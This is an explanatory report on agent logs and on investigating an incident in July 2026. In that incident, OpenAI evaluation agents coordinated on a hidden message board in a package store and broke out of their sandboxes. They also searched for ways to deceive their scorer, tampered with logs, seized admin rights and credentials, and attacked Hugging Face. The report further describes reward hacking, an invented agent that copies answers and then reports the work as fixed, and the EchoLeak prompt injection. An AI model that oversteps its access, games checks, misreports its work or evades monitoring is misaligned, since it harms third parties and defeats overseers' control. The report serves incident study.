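# Why Full Training and Evaluation Logs Matter for Explaining Unexpected Multi-Agent Behaviour

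## What do AI agents leave on record, and who holds the records?

An AI agent is one run of an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look for security flaws, and AI developers sometimes run thousands of them at once. As an agent works, the computers around it record the instructions it received, the text it wrote and the commands it ran. These records matter most when a group of agents does something nobody intended. In July 2026, for example, agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had meant to keep them apart. Several explanations usually fit what outsiders can see. The agents may have misread their instructions, copied one another, followed a badly written instruction to the letter, or repeated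 a habit that their training had rewarded.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or visit a website by itself, so a surrounding program does these things. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, the text that instructs the agent, and the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls.

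Many current models write out reasoning before they act. This text is called the chain of thought, and it is "raw" if nobody has summarised or edited it. The transcript is the step-by-step record of one agent's run: its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results.

An agent's prompt combines the user's request with text from several other sources. In Codex, OpenAI's servers contribute a system message, and the Codex software adds tool descriptions, general instructions and a note on which folders the agent may write to. The customer can add standing instructions, and the user's request comes last. The prompt also changes during the run, because Codex replaces the history with a condensed version once it grows too long. So if an agent breaks a rule at step 300, a list of everything that happened earlier won't show whether the rule was still in its prompt or had been dropped when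 the history was condensed.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then use reward to make it a competent agent. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the skill of today's agents to this kind of training. They explain that it works best for software because a program can check the result and errors show up quickly.

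Reward training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, whether or not the task's designers intended it. Getting a high score in an unintended way is called reward hacking. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code.

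An evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour. It looks much like a training task, except that the score does not change the model. A scorer decides whether the agent passed. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the scorer can be a program, a second model with a marking scheme, or a person. Scorers can wrongly pass an agent, as happens with reward hacking, or wrongly fail one. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

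### One run and its records

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an agent by asking it to fix a shop's invoicing program, which gets totals wrong whenever a customer has a discount. The scorer will run the repaired program on forty orders and check the totals. The agent reads the code, changes a line and runs the program, but several totals are still wrong. It then opens a folder it shares with other agents in the same test, finds a file with the correct totals for all forty orders, and rewrites the program to look up the totals instead of calculating them. In its final message, it writes "I have fixed the discount calculation." The program passes on all forty orders, but it can't calculate the total for an order that isn't in the file.

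Someone who saw only the score and the final message would count this as a success. The prompt would show whether the agent broke a rule. The copying would violate an instruction to "use only files in the project folder", but it would look more like a clumsy attempt to comply if the prompt had a standing instruction to build on other agents' work.

The transcript would show the order of events and the reasoning between them. Suppose the raw chain of thought includes the line "The totals are all here, a lookup would pass." That is good evidence that the agent was aiming for the score rather than a working program, but not proof, because written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues point out. A summary of the same passage might read "found reference data and completed the fix", which would leave out that evidence.

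Tool and network logs come from the machines the agent used. They record which files it opened and when, and which outside addresses it contacted, so they can be used to check the transcript. Anthropic separates a transcript from an outcome for this reason. Its example is an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" when the database may hold no reservation. Here the file log would confirm that the agent opened the list of totals, and the absence of network traffic would rule out a download.

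Another agent sent the list of totals, perhaps with a note saying, "Discount rounding can't be fixed, use these." The message record would show the note and which agent sent it. To find out how the sender obtained the totals, a reader would need the sender's own transcript.

The scorer's code would show that it only compared totals on those forty orders, which explains why a lookup table could pass. Its results would show the score of forty out of forty, and any later correction should be recorded beside that score, not replace it. *Log Files*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's testing toolkit, Inspect, keeps a score history containing the original value and each edit, with the edit's author and reason.

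Training records are the tasks, rewards, data, transcripts and model versions from a model's training. They might show that the model had earned rewards for lookup tables on hundreds of earlier tasks, or for relying on files from other agents. These are different habits with different remedies, and the transcript of one run is not enough to tell which one the model learned. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore wants investigators to be able to search training data and count how often similar incidents occurred in it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

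### What changes with many agents

In the invoice case, the most important event was the arrival of the file, which happened in another agent's run. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which agents can affect what the others do or know. They can do this through a message, a structured request or a folder that several agents read and write. One agent's output then becomes part of another's prompt, and the information needed to reconstruct events is scattered, with "no single record holding the whole picture".

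In their example, an office chatbot accurately passes an employee's request for a trip to Sydney to a booking agent, but the request doesn't include a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Each transcript looks reasonable alone, so an investigator has to compare the two to find the fault in the handoff.

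A single transcript can also mislead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, on the same server, each in a different programming language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and retaliated, disabling accounts and shutting down rival processes. A reader with only one of the transcripts would see what looks like an agent defending its work against a saboteur. The reader would need the other two prompts to learn that all three agents were following conflicting instructions.

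Similar behaviour can also be mistaken for coordination. In a separate Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice in the same situation. A record of messages would help to test this explanation, provided it covers more than private messages. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents kept colluding after researchers removed every direct channel, by matching prices on a public listings board.

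A group of agents can also cause harm together without any single agent's transcript looking harmful. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into innocuous-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025.

Collecting every transcript is therefore only a start, because someone still has to connect them. According to *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), the usual obstacle is that logs record agents' surface behaviour but not which information passed from one agent to the next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the outside researchers who examined the July 2026 incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied heavily on tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

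### Who holds the records

Whoever runs each part of the system is responsible for its records, so an investigator may have to approach several organisations. The table shows the usual arrangement for a commercial model that customers use over the internet.

| Record | Usual holder | What others usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer, which assembles it, and the customer for the parts it wrote | Little, unless a holder publishes it |
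| Transcript without raw reasoning | Whoever runs the agent | Excerpts |
| Raw chain of thought | The developer | A summary for the customer, selected quotations for the public |
| Tool and network logs | The owner of the machine or network | Traffic that reached their own systems |
| Messages between agents | The operator of the channel | Whatever the agents left in public places |
| Scorer code and results | The developer or outside tester that ran the evaluation | Overall scores, sometimes the code |
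| Training records | The developer | General descriptions |

Customers can see more than the public. OpenAI lets them open traces of the workflows they have built with its tools, but they do not get everything the model wrote. In the Codex exchanges that Bolin prints, the customer's software receives a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block with the rest. Some customers have also opted for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store their data. Their encrypted reasoning travels back and forth with each request, and OpenAI keeps the key but not the text. After an incident, these customers may therefore have reasoning that they cannot read without OpenAI's help.

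Other records are deleted after a set period. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Investigators who start more than 30 days after an incident may find that the records are gone.

An outside tester holds the logs of the evaluation itself. Inspect writes them to a folder on the tester's own computer, with each task's input, output, target answer and score. By default, it keeps the full raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. UK AISI notes that Inspect generally also logs the provider's reference numbers, which a tester can use to point the company to a particular request. This helps only if the company still has its own record of the request and agrees to check it.

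An affected third party, such as a company whose servers an agent has broken into, has its own network logs and can examine the damage. It can often establish what reached its systems and when. It cannot see the agent's prompt or reasoning, or tell from the traffic alone whether ten connections came from ten agents or one.

The public has even less access to these records. The incident databases that Ezell and colleagues reviewed draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and lack activity logs and system details. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that security researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose private data. The public notices explained what happened but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may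 have identified the text as foreign and complied anyway. Determining which explanation is correct would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which the notices did not include.

Companies have reasons to withhold such material. Transcripts can contain personal data, and prompts and training methods are commercially valuable. When companies do publish, they choose which extracts to release. For the July 2026 investigation, OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty raw chain-of-thought snippets in their published report, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company.

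### When is a record needed?

Every disclosure has drawbacks, so the main question throughout is when a record is needed to decide between explanations and when it is merely useful. A record is needed if two explanations fit all the other evidence but imply different contents for that record. It is merely useful if it adds detail, speed or confidence without ruling out either explanation. Which records are needed therefore depends on what one is trying to establish. The finished program and the file log are enough to establish that the invoicing agent copied its totals, so the chain of thought is merely useful for that purpose. The prompt is needed to establish whether the agent disobeyed anyone. Transcripts from that one test, however many there are, cannot show whether training had rewarded the habit.

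In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed an earlier collection of 184 failed runs that preserved what agents wrote but not what they received. They judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably work out which agent and which step had caused the failure without the missing inputs. In the rest, those inputs might have been useful but were not essential.

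They then assembled 220 failed runs with full records, gave AI models the correct answer to each task, and asked them to find the cause of the failure. The models named the responsible agent in 66% of cases when they had the full records and 54% when they saw only outputs. They identified the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, in 30% of cases with the full records and 17% with only outputs. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised accuracy on the decisive step from 30% to 33%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones would probably do better, so the gap between full and partial records is more informative than the accuracy figures themselves. Some of the difficulty lies in the cases, since the human experts who labelled the runs also had the full records and, on first reading, agreed less about the decisive step than about the responsible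 agent.

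## What happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Reconstructing the July 2026 incident requires three accounts that cover different parts of it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, covers April to late July and is the only source for most events before 7 July and after 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed events on its own servers. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' messages and reasoning, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Times are in UTC.

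### Early message boards and missed warnings

The first message boards appeared while OpenAI was training new models. Its agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant most of them to have no contact with one another. But they could install software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store that many agents shared. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the notes.

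Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission, and training continued. On 11 June, the company began training a "highly persistent" model that could read what earlier models had left in the store, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's later conference talk. This appears to be the internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1 and METR calls HPIM, which was behind most of the July activity.

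On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the package store. In this evaluation, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI received a more specific warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice.

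The activity continued until late on 4 July, when it overloaded the store and caused an outage. This time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account. OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July, and the rebuild wiped the board.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI wiped the message board on purpose. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the wipe as a side effect of the rebuild, and says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. If so, the information had not reached the people who needed it in July, even though OpenAI staff had identified the board in late May and again on 27 June.

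OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

Outsiders can check little of this early history. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before 6 July, which came from the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator rights. The transcript shows the agent discovering a message board on 26 June. OpenAI preserved the old store's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

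### From the restart to the attack

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The rebuilt store had closed the agents' known route to administrator rights, but shortly after midnight on 8 July an agent used the store to reach an outside website.

Many agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. The package store was one of the few things these agents could reach, so they searched it for a workaround.

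One of these agents, which took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task, started the main message board. It had noticed that many other agents were using the same store, and at about 23:00 on 8 July it posted a request for ideas. OpenAI dates the first post after the rebuild to 16:01 that day. The two accounts probably define a post differently, because Wijk and colleagues found that PHASEONE10841 had started making test entries in the store seven hours before it wrote to anyone. A smaller board also existed elsewhere in the store by 17:00.

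Three hours after the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but avoided relying on this method because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so submitting the calculated flags would have passed. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and this search led them to other companies' systems.

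On 9 July, agents took over a program run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. This gave them easier access to the internet and a base for later attacks. At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

The attack began early on Saturday 11 July. At about 04:40, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and others spread from there through the company's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% took part.

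OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a similar evaluation.

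Some reports date the break-in to 9 July, probably because Hugging Face's timeline begins then. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but the early part includes preparation on other parties' systems. In a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the intrusion into its own infrastructure lasted roughly two and a half days, which fits a start early on 11 July.

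### The mass exit and the lockout

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI-assisted analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The agents probably did not run out of budget, because many came from two batches with different start times and no agent on the board had mentioned a shared deadline. The investigators think it more likely that an outside process ended the runs, which could have been a person's decision, an automatic limit or a crash.

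Wijk and colleagues did not examine the ends of these transcripts, and OpenAI's list of key events does not include the exit. Logs from the system that starts and stops agents would be the obvious place to look.

Messages about Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, but the remaining agents were still doing damage. According to OpenAI's chronology, they collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions on the afternoon of 12 July and downloaded private source code shortly after midnight. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out and asked Modal to remove them from the hijacked program. One agent interpreted the resulting errors as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

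The agents still had access to OpenAI's own systems. On the morning of 13 July they regained administrator rights over the package store. By 19 July they had full control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. An alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs, 12 days after the restart.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know that its own agents had attacked the company. It was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its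 security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had discovered the activity on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to confirm that this activity was linked to the attack.

### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents, a small minority of those launched, used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. By their count, agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages and asked questions or made requests in 19,000.

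Coordinators assigned much of the work. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), found that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents worked on replacing the program they were supposed to break into, others on altering logs, and others on tampering with the scorer. They often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Nine of 30 runs that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. JAN183411 and others later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face in the same way, assigning agents to separate "lanes".

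Agents protected shared work by naming an owner for it and by posting HOLD, STOP or VETO. One agent found that it could send email from the hijacked program and considered asking a dataset's owner for access. It asked the board for consent, and another agent refused because this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. The first agent accepted the decision: "Clear VETO, do not email." The refusal came from 38148c, the same name as the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials, so agents that respected vetoes did not necessarily stay within the limits of the task.

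The system often broke down. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. On 13 July an agent admitted it had impersonated another by mistake and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the method, though one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

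Agents also risked ruining their own chances by running experiments for the group. On 9 July an agent volunteered to test whether it could force its virtual computer to reset, which others hoped would help them replace their targets. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Later, PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had nothing left to lose and the result could help hundreds.

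Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the calculated flag for their task and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One still had a very large budget but decided to end its run for the group, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agent 49903 had proposed a series of experiments to observe the scorer, but it cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high. Other agents took on work that they expected to benefit only their peers, so self-interest does not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

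The investigators relied on AI models to find and summarise many of these episodes, and they warn that this may make the coordination look more impressive than it was. As far as they could tell, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of 13 July. They also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so.

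### What the public learned, and when

The incident became public in stages over six weeks.

| Date | Source | Main new information |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first disclosure | An autonomous AI system had broken in, using an unknown model |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | The attackers were OpenAI models taking an evaluation |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline | Exact times, the number of recovered actions and the five datasets |
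| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The unnamed model was an internal prototype; agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been exchanging messages since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | The sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues' report | The size of the group and how it coordinated |

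The incident involved multiple agents, though early readers could easily have pictured a single attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed more than 17,000 recorded events to an "autonomous agent framework", and the summary of the company's later timeline refers throughout to "the agent". On 21 July, OpenAI described models searching for test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked.

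OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents and the size of their budgets to protect its intellectual property, and it has not named one of the outside services the agents used. Wijk and colleagues could not establish what the agents did with the administrator rights they regained on 13 July, or the result of the experiment run by the agent that called its sacrifice rational. They did not look closely at which answers agents submitted when their budgets ran out, so it is unclear how many cheated on the evaluation itself.

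## Which records can tell competing explanations apart?

The sequence of events in July 2026 is now fairly clear, but the agents' reasons are not. An agent that broke into Hugging Face may have thought its task allowed this, wanted a passing score regardless of what was allowed, or followed other agents. The traces on Hugging Face's servers would be the same in each case, so investigators need other records to tell these explanations apart.

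### How evidence favours an explanation

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if B is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if A is true)

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If A and B seemed equally likely and the ratio is 10, B is now ten times as likely as A. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however striking the evidence. The ratio for the break-in is close to 1 when comparing most of the proposed explanations, because people proposed them to account for it.

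The ratio also depends on how someone selects the evidence. In an invented example, a company holds 1,000 transcripts from an incident, and two explanations disagree about how common a certain motive was. The motive appears in 10 transcripts (1%) under explanation A and 500 (50%) under explanation B.

An outside investigator draws five transcripts at random, and all five show the motive. If we treat the draws as independent, the probability of this is about 3% under B and one in ten billion under A. The ratio is 50⁵, or roughly 300 million to one in favour of B. (The exact figure is higher still, because under A each draw uses up one of only ten such transcripts.)

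Now suppose the company picks the five transcripts itself. It could find five among the 500 that exist under B or among the ten that exist under A, so both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. The five transcripts might be word for word the same as the investigator's. They prove that the motive occurred at least five times, which matters if someone has denied that it occurred at all, but they give almost no evidence of how common it was.

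A company can make its own selection more informative. It could publish twenty examples, which would be impossible under A. It could also state its search rule, how many transcripts it searched, and how many matched.

Counts are weaker evidence when an AI model does the counting and makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches every transcript that shows the motive but also flags 20% of those that don't. It would flag 60% of transcripts under B and about 21% under A. If a randomly drawn transcript were flagged, that would favour B over A by a factor of about 3, compared with 50 for a perfect classifier.

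Both problems affect the published evidence on July. Wijk and colleagues chose their quotations for importance, and OpenAI limited them to thirty raw snippets, so the quotations show that certain reasoning occurred but not how often. Most of their counts of motives and behaviour come from AI classifiers with unpublished error rates.

### Matching records to causes

A likelihood ratio requires at least two explanations. Ezell and colleagues offer a systematic way to generate them, modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash through the pilot's error to its organisational causes. Their framework sorts possible causes of an incident into three groups.

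System factors are choices by the developer that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the program around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the case and include how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it came across. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use this term only for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

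They illustrate cognitive errors with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscriptions need recurring charges (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action).

One incident can involve all three groups. In the EchoLeak case, the malicious email was a contextual factor and the lack of an effective filter was a system factor. If the model treated the hidden text as its user's request, that was a cognitive error. Because these causes can act together, evidence for one need not count against the others.

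Ezell and colleagues then list the information that can reveal each group. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. System documentation and access cover how the developer built the system, and include the means to run it again. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what state it was in. Their matching, in condensed form, looks like this:

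| Record | Helps identify system factors | Helps identify contextual factors | Helps identify cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts and outside information | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the program around the model | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning, actions and timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation, change logs and system components | Yes | No | No |
| Model settings, and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
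| Tool functions, versions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" means only that a record can help identify a factor, not that it can tell two factors apart. Some of the "no" entries also seem too strict. The matching lists user prompts as no help with cognitive errors, but an investigator can hardly show that an agent misread an instruction without having the instruction. The matching also has no entry for a scorer's code or settings, which turned out to be crucial in July.

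The framework separates what a company should report from what it should keep. An incident report should contain:

- the activity log, redacted or limited to its non-sensitive parts
- the exact version of the model and system
- settings that someone would need to reproduce the run, such as random seeds
- links to public documentation
- a description of each tool, including what it could do and what access it required

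Developers should retain much more information and share it if investigators ask. Ezell and colleagues want them to store complete inputs and outputs for every component, with timestamps and identifiers, and to log changes to each model version. They should also record how the agent gained access to each tool. In the July case, this record would distinguish an agent using a login that OpenAI had supplied from one using a login it had found online. Developers would keep logs for a standard period, longer for risky uses such as financial decisions, and longer still once an investigation needs them. In severe cases, investigators should be able to run the same model version in the same environment.

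### Rival explanations of the July attack

At least five explanations of the attack are worth testing. For each, the table gives a prediction that distinguishes it from the others and the record needed to check that prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misread the scope of their task | Their reasoning treats Hugging Face as a permitted target | Prompt and raw chain of thought |
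| Agents wanted to pass impossible tasks | They pursue whatever they think will earn a pass, and agents with solvable tasks rarely join | Raw chain of thought, task assignments and scorer settings |
| Agents meant to deceive humans, not only a scorer | They plan around human readers | Raw chain of thought, plus what they wrote to outsiders |
| Peers drew agents in | Similar agents that never found the board behave better | Transcripts from on and off the board |
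| The board attracted agents that were already cheating | Similar agents that never found the board behave about as badly | Transcripts from on and off the board |

#### Misread instructions

Wijk and colleagues report that the prompts told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. That makes it less likely that the agents misunderstood their instructions. But they summarise the wording instead of quoting it, so a reader of their report cannot judge whether the prompts read as a prohibition or only as a condition for passing.

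The agents' reasoning is stronger evidence. Wijk and colleagues ran AI classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged doing something unintended, but found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

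A sample this small can rule out a common misreading but not a rare one. If half of the agents had misread their scope, the chance of seeing no example in ten random transcripts would be about one in a thousand. If 5% had misread it, the chance would be 60% with ten transcripts and 21% with thirty. These figures assume that the classifier misses nothing. They also apply only to agents close to the attack, because the sample came from a set that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion.

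Some agents may instead have known that their task did not cover Hugging Face but believed that the message board could authorise the attack. One agent noticed that it had obtained credentials for a cloud service, saw that nobody on the board had posted a HOLD, and took this to mean it could see what the credentials opened. In the framework's terms, this is a decision-making error because the agent put its peers' rules above its instructions. A clearer prompt would probably not have prevented it. An OpenAI researcher suggested that agents had learned in training to act on each other's requests, which only training records could confirm.

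At least one agent stopped where OpenAI would have wanted it to. It concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second agent decided on ethical grounds not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept exploring with its stolen credentials.

#### Impossible tasks

OpenAI calls the attack a by-product of models "attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". This leaves open whether the agents were looking for answers or for a way past the scorer. The most detailed evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read these transcripts and tag every motive it detected.

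| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so these counts cannot show which motive mattered more. When the model had to choose a primary motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Even these categories overlap, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer had treated that agent. Some agents had no clear plan. JAN183411, which later coordinated much of the attack, hoped to find earlier agents' logs and thought that even failed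 attempts "could have novel exploration".

The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail. The sample also contains only agents that joined the attack, all in the same hour. If agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain why the others joined.

How the agents used the answers is more informative. According to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), they could calculate any flag within four hours. Agents that only wanted the right answer would have submitted the flags they calculated, but these agents held back because they feared the scorer. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, in case the scorer later found it in their transcripts. This behaviour is much more likely if the agents wanted to pass than if they only wanted the right answer.

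The effect of the impossible tasks is harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had "usually" received an impossible task, but they give no proportion. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible. If that is right and OpenAI spread its runs evenly across the targets, even 20,000 runs would have included at least 6,000 with impossible tasks, five times the number of agents on the board. Receiving an impossible task would therefore not have been enough to lead an agent to the board.

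Matching a list of every run's task with the list of agents on the board would show how strongly having an impossible task was connected with ending up there. Suppose that 35% of all runs had impossible tasks. If 90% of the agents on the board had them, agents with impossible tasks were about 17 times as likely to end up there as other agents. If only 40% did, they were about 1.2 times as likely. OpenAI could publish this comparison without releasing any of the agents' reasoning.

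The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks, but if 30–40% were impossible, as the creators estimated, at least 30% should have gone unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or it may hold for target programs but not for tasks. Alternatively, models may have passed some impossible tasks by an unintended route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. The transcripts of the successful runs would show which explanation is correct.

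An earlier case suggests that an impossible task can lead an agent to attempt a break-in without encouragement from peers. On 8 May, four days before the first note appeared in the package store, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to get online by attacking the store. Because OpenAI chose to publish this example, it doesn't show how often such attempts happen.

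#### The check that did not exist

The agents wrongly thought that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. Wijk and colleagues say the agents took this idea from the published ExploitGym paper. The warning in the agents' prompt was consistent with it.

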